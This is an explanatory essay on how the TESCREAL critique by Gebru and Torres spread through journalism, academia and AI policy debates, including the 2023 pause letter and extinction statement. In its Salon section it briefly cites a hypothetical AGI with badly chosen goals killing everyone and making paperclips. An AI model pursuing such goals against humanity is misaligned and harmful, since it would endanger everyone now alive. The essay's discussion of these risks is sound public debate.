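# How the TESCREAL critique spread and was received in journalism, academia and AI policy

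## What the TESCREAL critique claims

TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023. They argue that the movements form one group, that the group descends from twentieth-century eugenics, and that its beliefs drive the race between companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Newspapers were already using the word when the journal *First Monday* published their full paper in April 2024.

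The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. With dates from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular web guide to the paper, they stand for the following:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to re-engineer the human body and mind, until their descendants are "posthuman".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one, and had its home in the Extropy Institute (1988–2006).
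- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a "Singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself and technological change outruns human understanding.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in a 2010 manifesto, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason with fewer biases.
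- Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and at first concentrated on global poverty.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

### The two authors

Gebru researches bias in AI systems and co-founded Black in AI. She left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. In an interview about the dispute, she told the journalist Angwin that companies were racing to build ever larger models "for no reason". She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose research includes the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data for AI companies.

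By contrast, Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, spent about a decade among longtermists before turning against the movement. In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving. Reading scholars who were not white men had made the movement's picture of the future look impoverished. The arguments in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value people who may never exist, were weaker than Torres had hoped. And the history of utopian movements that became violent suggested that longtermism might become violent too, since a perfect future can seem to justify almost any means.

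The acronym began as shorthand for a list of ideologies. Gebru had approached Torres about a paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, and they kept having to list the ideologies in the draft. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI, was a typical example. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, knew Goertzel, had close ties to the rationalists, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres said that repeating all of this for every person was unmanageable.

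### The separate claims

Later reviewers accept some parts of the critique and reject others, so it helps to take the parts one at a time.

Calling the seven movements a bundle means claiming that they share enough people, ideas and history for a critic to treat them as one. Torres made the case at length in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, comparing the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another without clear borders. Much of the evidence is biographical, like the facts about Bostrom. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but keeps the letter because later movements inherited its values. The number of people in the bundle depends on the meaning of "TESCREAList", which has shifted. In the June essay, Torres first used it for someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later for anyone with links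 to more than one. The 2024 paper extends it to people who only appear to endorse any of them.

The critique also claims that these beliefs help explain why the race to build AGI began. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but argues that profit alone does not explain why anyone set out to build AGI. To explain it, Gebru and Torres point to founders and funders. In the figures that Globaia takes from their paper, the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding. Gebru and Torres do not say that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, or has even heard of them. Their claim concerns the people who set the goals and pay for the work. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry,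 Torres says that this search for the root causes of the race distinguishes the framework from other criticism of AI companies, which looks at consequences such as pollution or the exploitation of workers.

Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, whose founder, Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human "stock" by influencing who had children. California forcibly sterilised people under its eugenics programme until 1979. Gebru and Torres also describe a second wave of eugenics, whose proponents hoped to alter people within a single generation using genetic engineering and other new technologies. They see transhumanism as the link between the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Defenders of human enhancement reply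 that they want free personal choice, whereas the old eugenicists used state power. This position is known as "liberal eugenics". Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive in the movements today. They cite a preoccupation with IQ, approving references to Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and a 1996 message to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. They also note that Bostrom listed falling average intelligence, caused by higher birth rates among the less gifted, as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some later reviewers took roughly the position that one can accept the movements' ancestry and still doubt that it reveals much about an effective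 altruist who buys mosquito nets.

Gebru and Torres also call the bundle a secular religion. Torres compares it with Christianity almost point by point. In this account, atheists who missed the consolations of Christianity devised a heaven to be reached by engineering, with eternal life for posthumans and a kind of resurrection for people whose bodies are frozen at death. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it turns on its makers. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists this mix of paradise and apocalypse among the properties that Gebru and Torres attribute to all seven ideologies. Gebru emphasizes the donors. In her view, the creed suits billionaires because they can follow it by trying to save humanity in the far future, without giving up their wealth or treating their workers better now.

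The critique also claims that AI's optimists and pessimists share one vision, so a person who campaigns against AGI can be as much a TESCREAList as one who sells it. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, while the people their opponents call "doomers" expect it to cause catastrophe. According to Torres, both camps imagine the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres's example is Yudkowsky, who looked forward to the singularity until the early 2000s, then came to fear it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruism and effective accelerationism, a pro-AI movement that began online in 2022, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Gebru adds that each alarm about AGI has produced another company trying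 to build it. Fear of what Google might do with DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and people who thought OpenAI too careless left to found Anthropic.

The paper recommends that developers stop trying to build AGI and work on systems with defined tasks. It argues that engineers cannot test whether a product is safe unless they know what it is for. Testers can measure how often a program fails to detect one crop disease or translate one pair of languages, because its task is specified. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such specification, and its builders do not agree on what AGI means. The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. The safety argument does not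 depend on the history of eugenics, so someone who rejects the bundle claim could still accept it.

The distraction argument is that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI does now. It does not depend on the acronym either. Gebru and Torres give it two forms. The first concerns priorities and comes from longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. If so, improving their chance of existing by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ expected lives, over a hundred million times the world's present population. Next to that number, the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty are negligible. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the critics an example when an interviewer raised present dangers such as biometric surveillance and he answered that once everyone is extinct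 all the other issues "cease to even matter".

The other form concerns accountability. According to Jaiswal, the authors argue that a company can present itself as humanity's guardian by describing its pursuit of AGI as safety work, while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. This charge about how companies behave could be true even if the risk of extinction were real.

### AI ethics and AI safety

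When the TESCREAL label appeared, the field had already divided into AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. AI safety, as used here, concerns severe or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, with effective altruism as a strong later influence, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and social studies of science. Safety researchers tend to attribute a system's failure to someone giving it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to look at the society that produced the data and at who decided to use the system on whom.

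The ethics side's standing complaint about the safety side is the distraction argument. The safety side's complaint in return, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. To see how far apart the two groups work, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted papers and authors by their keywords, and mapped co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. But by the same keyword method, about half of those authors had published work that touched on both subjects.

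Safety research has meanwhile overtaken ethics research at the main technical conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The growth figure is more informative than this contrast in content, which comes partly from the sorting method. The study put each paper in only one category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. Silva also takes a side in the dispute, citing the eugenics claim with approval.

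Gebru and Torres had seen this divide from opposite sides, and their acronym gave the ethics side a name for what it disliked about the other. It also grouped safety researchers with the accelerationists, whom many safety researchers regard as their main opponents, and this grouping caused much of the anger in the later disputes.

### Four uses of a label

Writers use "TESCREAL" in four ways, so counting how often it appears in print would reveal little about its reception. They can argue for the grouping, as Torres did in Truthdig, by giving reasons why the seven movements belong together. They can use the term as shorthand, taking the grouping for granted, as when an earlier version of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* listed a cryptocurrency investor's gift to the Future of Life Institute as a "$665 million TESCREAL donation". They can dispute it, as Brennan does in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*,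 which defines transhumanism much as Torres does and then asks whether the label is informative. Or they can adopt it for themselves, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did when he put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

The cases below are grouped by these four uses. Shorthand needs the most care, because a journalist who calls someone a TESCREAList in passing may have considered the argument and accepted it, or may only be using a convenient label.

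## From social media to the Financial Times in early 2023

Gebru was presenting the critique before most people had heard its name. On 15 February 2023 she spoke to about 150 people at Stanford University. The Stanford Daily's report on the talk, *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), does not contain the word TESCREAL. According to the report, she asked why anyone would build "some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god", and who would get to live in the utopia that technology companies promise. She traced AGI to first-wave eugenics and argued that transhumanism is inherently discriminatory, because anyone who defines an enhanced human ends up ranking people, as earlier eugenicists did. She recommended building well-defined systems for particular tasks, as the later paper also did.

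The talk's title, "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI", is close to the subtitle of the eventual paper. Gebru also gave the talk at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and a recording went online. She gave it again at Middlebury College on 24 April, and a student's notes on it appear in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures* (Ellingwood, 2023). One person recommended the recording to effective altruists, expecting them to agree with much of its last part, on why AGI is unsafe to build, but the recommendation ended up with a negative score.

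On 13 March Torres introduced the acronym to a wider public in a social media thread that gave reasons for grouping the seven movements. Torres also mentioned that the paper was under review. Journalists could then cite the argument in outline, but could not look up the evidence for it in a journal.

Gebru was also posting about the same people and organisations, often without the acronym. upcarta's *Timnit Gebru*, a collection of her recommendations, includes a tweet of 10 March urging followers to read a paper on "actual safety" by the engineer Heidy Khlaaf, as opposed to the "co-opted 'AI safety'". On 1 April she pointed them to a gloomy 2022 post by Yudkowsky and compared his circle to a cult in its last stages that still received billions of dollars and admiring press. Followers who saw the term TESCREAL in her feed would probably have known whom it was aimed at.

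### The first articles

Solana, an opponent of the critique, was one of the earliest writers to spell out the acronym in the press. In early April he went through the recorded talk to ridicule it in *Robots are Racist*, an issue of his technology newsletter Pirate Wires. Much of the piece is personal abuse, and Solana is not neutral, since he says he has known Peter Thiel, one of the investors Gebru names, for fifteen years. But he also objects on factual grounds to Gebru's presentation of Bostrom, Musk and Yudkowsky as people behind the pursuit of AGI. He argues that Bostrom has spent his career warning about existential risk, that Musk calls AGI the greatest danger to civilisation, and that Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of stopping work on it.

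Solana also attacks what he takes to be Gebru's argument that the people building AGI must be eugenicists because they are utopians and utopian thinking descends from eugenics. He grants her a few points, including that a successful OpenAI would probably concentrate power to an unprecedented degree.

Gebru and Torres see a shared vision in enthusiasts and alarmists. Whether this answers Solana's point about Yudkowsky depends on what the label is for. A shared vision may be enough to explain where the idea of AGI came from. It is much less useful for predicting what someone will do about AGI now, because one TESCREAList may want to build it and another may want to ban it.

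The word entered mainstream business news three weeks later, on 27 April, when Business Insider published Melia Russell and Julia Black's long profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Gebru and Torres appeared in it as critics, urging Altman not to pursue TESCREAL ideals, which he was in a position to act on.

Gebru already knew Black's work. In a tweet on 4 April, copied at upcarta, she had recommended Black's article on the podcaster Lex Fridman, recalled an earlier one on pronatalists (people who campaign for higher birth rates), and called her "one of the few on to these people". The tweet suggests that the label first reached a big news site through a reporter who was already covering the same circles, but it is not evidence that Gebru supplied the label or proposed the profile.

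### Troy's version

Four days after the profile, *Understanding TESCREAL*, by the columnist Troy, explained the full acronym to readers of The Washington Spectator, a small political periodical. Business Insider had focused on one man, but Troy described a political realignment. He argued that Silicon Valley's reputation for progressive politics was out of date, and that the contrarian views of figures such as Musk and Bankman-Fried were merging with right-wing movements. He repeated the claim that the TESCREAL movements form a bundle, comparing them to a Venn diagram of overlapping beliefs, and described their followers as people for whom the end justifies the means. He was more careful about eugenics, writing that some people saw a resemblance and others rejected the charge.

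Troy's most striking addition was a link to Russia. He took the C in the acronym to mean the Russian Cosmism of Nikolai Fyodorov, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky, who looked forward to space colonisation, the resurrection of the dead or a kind of global brain. He noted that Vernadsky had influenced Vladimir Putin's chief of staff and that a leading scholar of Russian nationalism treats Cosmism as fundamental to it. From this he concluded that the TESCREAL ideologies are integral to "Eurasianism", a worldview that sets Russia and its neighbours against the Atlantic powers. He also concluded that readers should check these ideologies for alignment with Putin's agenda.

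Troy's argument differs from the one Gebru and Torres make. The C in their acronym refers to Goertzel's modern cosmism. A resemblance between Goertzel and the Russian thinkers would not make an effective altruist in Oxford part of a Eurasianist project, and Troy offers little else to connect them. He also places the bundle close to men's rights activists and "pick-up artists", arguing that all of them attract contrarian young men, which is an even weaker argument.

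Troy quotes nobody who defends the movements. He acknowledges the obvious objection that such a bundle "might seem to be dangerously reductive", but replies that the world is dividing into rival camps anyway and that he had noticed the same overlaps independently. He also draws the odd policy conclusion that the biggest present risk from AI is that alarmists will exploit fear of it to push through sweeping reforms. Gebru agreed with him about the alarmists, but she was also telling audiences that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and should stop, which would itself be a sweeping reform.

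### The Financial Times and VentureBeat

On 10 May the science columnist Anjana Ahuja used the word in the Financial Times, eight weeks after Torres's thread and twelve after the Stanford talk. Under the headline "We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries", she asked what the people with influence over AI believe, whereas Troy had asked whose side the ideologies were on in a contest over liberal democracy. She connected the ideologies with Thiel, with Musk and his brain-implant company Neuralink, and with Bostrom and Yudkowsky as leading thinkers. She also took up the distraction argument.

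Her demand for scrutiny is easier to accept than Troy's thesis because it requires no view about Russia or the American right. A reader could doubt that the seven movements form a unit and still want to know what someone who puts chips in people's brains thinks about the future of the species. The column also carried more weight than anything before it because it appeared in the Financial Times. A year later, Brennan set out to rebut the concept and named two publications as having endorsed it, the Financial Times and Scientific American. The Financial Times endorsement came from a columnist, however, and did not commit the newspaper's reporters to anything.

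By mid-June Torres was listing VentureBeat, a technology news site, among the outlets that had "used or investigated" the word. But the arguments also spread without the word, including in VentureBeat's own coverage. On 31 May, the day after hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the site published a long article on researchers who objected to the "doomer" narrative. They made the distraction argument at length and never mentioned TESCREAL. Sara Hooker, the head of the non-profit Cohere for AI, said that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a major machine-learning conference that month, and worried that talk of it displaced work on systems that millions of people already use. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face cited a tweet in which Gebru compared the stream of extinction warnings to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods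 a website with traffic so that nobody else can reach it.

Two of the researchers in the article made points that weaken the case for the acronym, though neither was discussing it. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that the people worried about existential risk are not a monolithic group. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, said that organisations such as the Future of Life Institute raise funds by persuading donors that the danger is real, just as researchers like him raise funds by promising scientific and economic benefits. He did not doubt their sincerity. His account would explain why the warnings are so loud without assuming a shared ideology, let alone one descended from eugenics. The article includes no interview with a signatory of the statement, although Riedl acknowledged the signatories' position that one can worry about distant and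 present harms together.

Around the same time, in VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, the AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho raised concerns about effective altruism as a funder of AGI work. His criticism covered only one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym. The acronym itself had appeared on the site by July, in an article on Musk's new company xAI.

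### Torres's own account

Newspapers had been using the word for weeks before either author published a full written case for it. On 14 June Troy released a podcast interview with them both that ran for more than an hour and a half. Metacast's *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres* (2023) introduces them as "two prominent critics of AI doomerism". Torres's long essay appeared in Truthdig the next day, 15 June. Two transhumanist writers had already published a rebuttal on 12 June.

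Torres opened the essay by listing the publications that had picked up the label and predicting that more would follow. The list includes Troy's article, which interprets cosmism as Russian cosmism. Torres doesn't comment on that interpretation, though the essay later explains cosmism only through Goertzel.

This essay has a wider target than the other early pieces. Torres places the whole AI debate on a line, with doomers such as Yudkowsky at one end, accelerationists such as Andreessen at the other, and the Future of Life Institute as a moderate in between. The essay also gives more detail about money and personal commitments than the news pieces. Altman, for example, had put $180 million into a company that aims to prolong life, and had signed up with another that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them to a computer. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, had co-founded both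 the Future of Life Institute and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

Torres quotes the targets extensively, but only from things they had already written or said, and none of them gets to reply. Torres writes as a former member with "a moral obligation to educate people", and some of the claims are correspondingly large. One is that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework. But the profit motive, which Torres also accepts, explains a good deal of it without that framework, as Dietterich's remarks about funding had just illustrated.

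The Truthdig essay reached readers outside technology. The Center for Genetics and Society, a non-profit that follows the politics of human genetic engineering, reposted the essay's opening under the same date. Six weeks later, on 28 July, Truthdig hosted the two authors' public conversation.

### Why it spread so quickly

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months general readers wanted to know who was building such systems and why. This was good timing for anyone with a theory about the beliefs of AI's leaders. In late March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI training, and Yudkowsky then argued in Time for air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. The letter and the article made people who feared AI as newsworthy as its developers. Solana, Troy and Torres all used the data centre argument as an example, for quite different purposes.

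The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business. Writers explaining effective altruism to the public had previously had to start with charity, but now they could use the fraud case, as Troy and Torres both did.

The row over Bostrom's 1996 email did something similar for the eugenics claim, and this time a critic helped to make the news, because Torres had found the email. According to Torres, Bostrom's apology that January covered his use of a racial slur but not his claim about race and intelligence. Gebru kept returning to the episode, and in posts from late May complained that The New York Times had profiled Bostrom within weeks of the scandal, that the pause letter had cited him, and that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had now cited him too. On 24 May People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted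 the thread in an article that named Altman, Musk and Bankman-Fried among Bostrom's admirers. An old mailing-list email would not have drawn much attention by itself, but Bostrom's work kept appearing in AI news, so the episode made the history of eugenics look current.

Gebru's and Torres's existing reputations also mattered. Nature had named Gebru one of the ten people who shaped science in 2021, and Time had put her among the world's most influential people. Solana cites these honours in complaining that the press loves no AI ethicist more. Torres was already a regular essayist on longtermism, and had published a piece in Salon on fears of human extinction four days before the one in Truthdig. An unknown academic with the same acronym and unpublished paper would probably have had to wait for journal publication to get this attention.

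Journal publication came last, eleven months after Ahuja's column and thirteen months after the thread in which Torres described the paper as under review. A columnist can properly borrow a useful word from a draft, and a list of seven movements doesn't need peer review. But the claims that the movements share a history, and that this history goes back to eugenics, do need it. In May 2023, a newspaper reader who wanted to check those claims had only a recorded talk and a social media thread to consult, and a reader who started with Troy would have learned about a different cosmism from the one in the paper.

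## The disputes over the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 moved the dispute from what technology leaders believe to what governments should do. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* was dated 22 March, nine days after Torres's thread. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, independent audits and legal liability for harm.

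The pause letter asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, outnumber and replace humans, or take control of civilisation. In an FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said the pause would cover only the largest training runs, and compared it to biologists' halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and the institute's page lists 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping. Yudkowsky welcomed the letter but refused to sign it, according to *On the FLI Open Letter*, a round-up of reactions on LessWrong.

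The other appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures, which made it easy to sign. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed this much vaguer sentence, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out. So did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories.

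### The critics' answers

The first work cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper on large language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Its authors did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell published a reply on DAIR's site.

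In a passage that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They argued that talk of digital minds misleads people into trusting the output of systems like ChatGPT and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

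In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they also attacked the institute's beliefs. They wrote, in a passage Axbom (2023) reproduces, that such a letter was no surprise from "a longtermist organization" whose vision includes enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. That description also covers transhumanism and cosmism, but they named only longtermism there, although the TESCREAL acronym had been public for eighteen days. Instead of a pause, they wanted regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to the statement's summary.

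Press coverage followed the same pattern. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* identifies the issue as longtermism and its alleged roots in eugenics, without using the acronym. Torres told the magazine that longtermists had started the AI race themselves and were now frightened by its speed. Torres also objected that the letter ignored harms already done, such as the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material for OpenAI. This objection is accurate, since the letter mentions neither data workers nor discrimination. Torres's point about who started the race is a weaker objection to the pause, because people who helped start it can still be right that it is going too fast.

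Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million. Mitchell also objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

Torres responded to the extinction statement on Twitter the day it came out, again without using the acronym. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) records Torres's argument that elites care about extinction because it would kill them too, and do not sign similar statements about lesser harms to marginalised people. Torres argued that marginalised people lose either way, because they die with everyone else if AGI kills everyone, and society goes on ignoring them if the money goes into preventing a hypothetical AGI disaster.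 The second claim holds only if the risk is very small, since reducing a substantial risk would help marginalised people as much as anyone.

Gebru spoke the following week at RightsCon, a large digital rights conference in Costa Rica. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, quotes her as calling talk of existential risk "a diversion tactic" by "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She added that Hinton had recently compared GPT-4 to a butterfly and was now calling it an existential risk, and asked why anyone took such people seriously. The quoted remarks concern money and consistency, and use neither the acronym TESCREAL nor the word longtermism. Hinton is an awkward example for the point about money, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

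In these remarks, Gebru spoke about the environmental harm of large models and the trauma of badly paid content moderators, but she did not ask for a particular law. That June she also signed a Statement on AI Harms and Policy, according to the list of signatories from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Another signatory, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, would not choose between present harms and uncertain future hazards. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cites a working group's view that both "warrant urgent attention".

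### Torres in Salon

Of these responses, only Torres's Salon article of 11 June, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), used the acronym, and it did so throughout. Torres conceded that not everyone who had signed the May statement was a TESCREAList, but claimed that many notable signatories were and that at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding came from the TESCREAL community.

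Most of the article is about the word "extinction", which Torres divides into three possibilities:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humanity leaves successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

According to Torres, most people fear terminal extinction, while TESCREALists care only about final and normative extinction and would not mourn *Homo sapiens* if conscious digital beings took its place. Torres cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 for replacing humanity with artificial creatures that have better lives, and Google co-founder Larry Page, who has called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Some of Torres's other examples are less convincing. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, wrote that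 humans might reach their full potential by being transformed into something else, which is compatible with wanting everyone now alive to survive. Torres also calls it "my guess" that virtually all TESCREALists regard a digital future as inevitable.

The article ends with advice to read warnings about extinction "with caution". Torres proposes no policy, and the argument gives little reason to oppose the statement. In Torres's own example, an AGI with badly chosen goals kills everyone and spends eternity making paperclips. Ordinary readers would call that a catastrophe, and on Torres's account TESCREALists would too, because they would consider the paperclip maker a worthless successor. The two groups would disagree about a future in which admirable machines gradually replace humanity. That disagreement would matter a great deal in writing a legal definition of safe AGI, but the 22-word statement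 contains no such definition.

### From an ideology to a policy

None of these texts sets out the whole argument from the beliefs of the people giving the warning to the rejection of their policy. Assembled from the pieces, it would go roughly like this:

1. The people who wrote and paid for the warning are longtermists, or TESCREALists.
2. Their ideology gives them reasons to dwell on extinction that most of the public does not share.
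3. So the warning comes from their ideology and not from evidence about AI.
4. So governments should reject the policy, or redirect it towards present harms.

An ideological reason to worry is a weak basis for concluding that someone has no evidence, because people with odd reasons for looking out for a danger may still find a real one. Even if the ideology did produce the warning, rejecting the policy would also require showing that there are no good grounds for it that an outsider could accept. A critic has to examine the grounds to show this, and at that point the letter writers' beliefs no longer matter to the argument.

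The "Stochastic Parrots" authors did examine some of the letter's arguments. They accepted watermarking even though a longtermist organisation had recommended it. They opposed the rest mainly by arguing that language models are not minds and that companies are answerable for what they build. Whether those claims are true does not depend on the Future of Life Institute's views about posthumans.

Still, a speaker's motives sometimes do matter in judging a policy, such as when the audience has to take the speaker's word. The extinction statement contains no argument, and the Center for AI Safety said it was partly meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Because the statement appeals to authority, it is reasonable to ask who the authorities are and who pays them. Commercial interests may matter more here than ideology. Altman ran a company that any new rules would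 affect, and Musk, who had called for a pause in March, had an AI company of his own by July.

Motives also matter when a policy leaves someone a lot of discretion. Under the pause letter, laboratories and independent experts would have decided what counts as safe, and people content for machines to replace humanity might decide differently from others. This is the best use of Torres's distinctions, but it is a reason to care about who makes those decisions, not an objection to a pause.

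The case for a policy may also depend on its advocates' values. If the only reason to spend money on preventing extinction were Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future people, anyone who rejects longtermist arithmetic could reject the spending. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement relies on that arithmetic.

Some people who think the extinction warnings are wrong also object to judging them by the motives behind them. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng attributes the fears more to science fiction than to science and lists what people might gain by spreading them, including attention, investment and burdensome rules for their competitors. He adds that he argues about what a policy would do because motives are hard to guess in any particular case. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn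 and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a similar reply to the TESCREAL charge from researchers inside and outside AI safety, who say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believe. The paper also finds that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals.

In a footnote to the pause letter, the institute listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of dangerous technologies that society had already paused. Many transhumanists want germline modification, yet this supposedly TESCREAL organisation cited the halt to it as a good precedent. An organisation's ideological ancestry is therefore an unreliable guide to the policies it supports. The footnote does not refute the eugenics claim, which concerns the history of ideas.

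### Why people signed

The argument's opening premise, about who was behind the warnings, fits the organisers much better than the signatories. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority of respondents did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. The respondents wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public.

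These signatories shared many worries with the letter's critics, including misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, concentrated power and environmental damage. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the approach "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, said that no civil engineer would build a new kind of bridge and simply let the public try it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market.

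The sample is small and self-selected. The questionnaire also had no question about effective altruism or any of the other movements, so how many respondents belonged to one is unknown. The responses do show that people could sign without accepting a longtermist case for the pause. O'Callahan (2023), another supporter of the pause, made the same point on his blog, writing that he took the risk of extinction seriously but thought mass unemployment and similar problems were together enough reason to slow down.

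The interviews also offer some support to the letter's critics. Vardi rejected nearly every line and still appeared on the list, so a long list of distinguished names was weaker evidence of agreement than newspaper readers would have assumed. Mitchell had complained that the letter fixed a set of priorities, and signatories with other priorities did help to publicise the institute's priorities.

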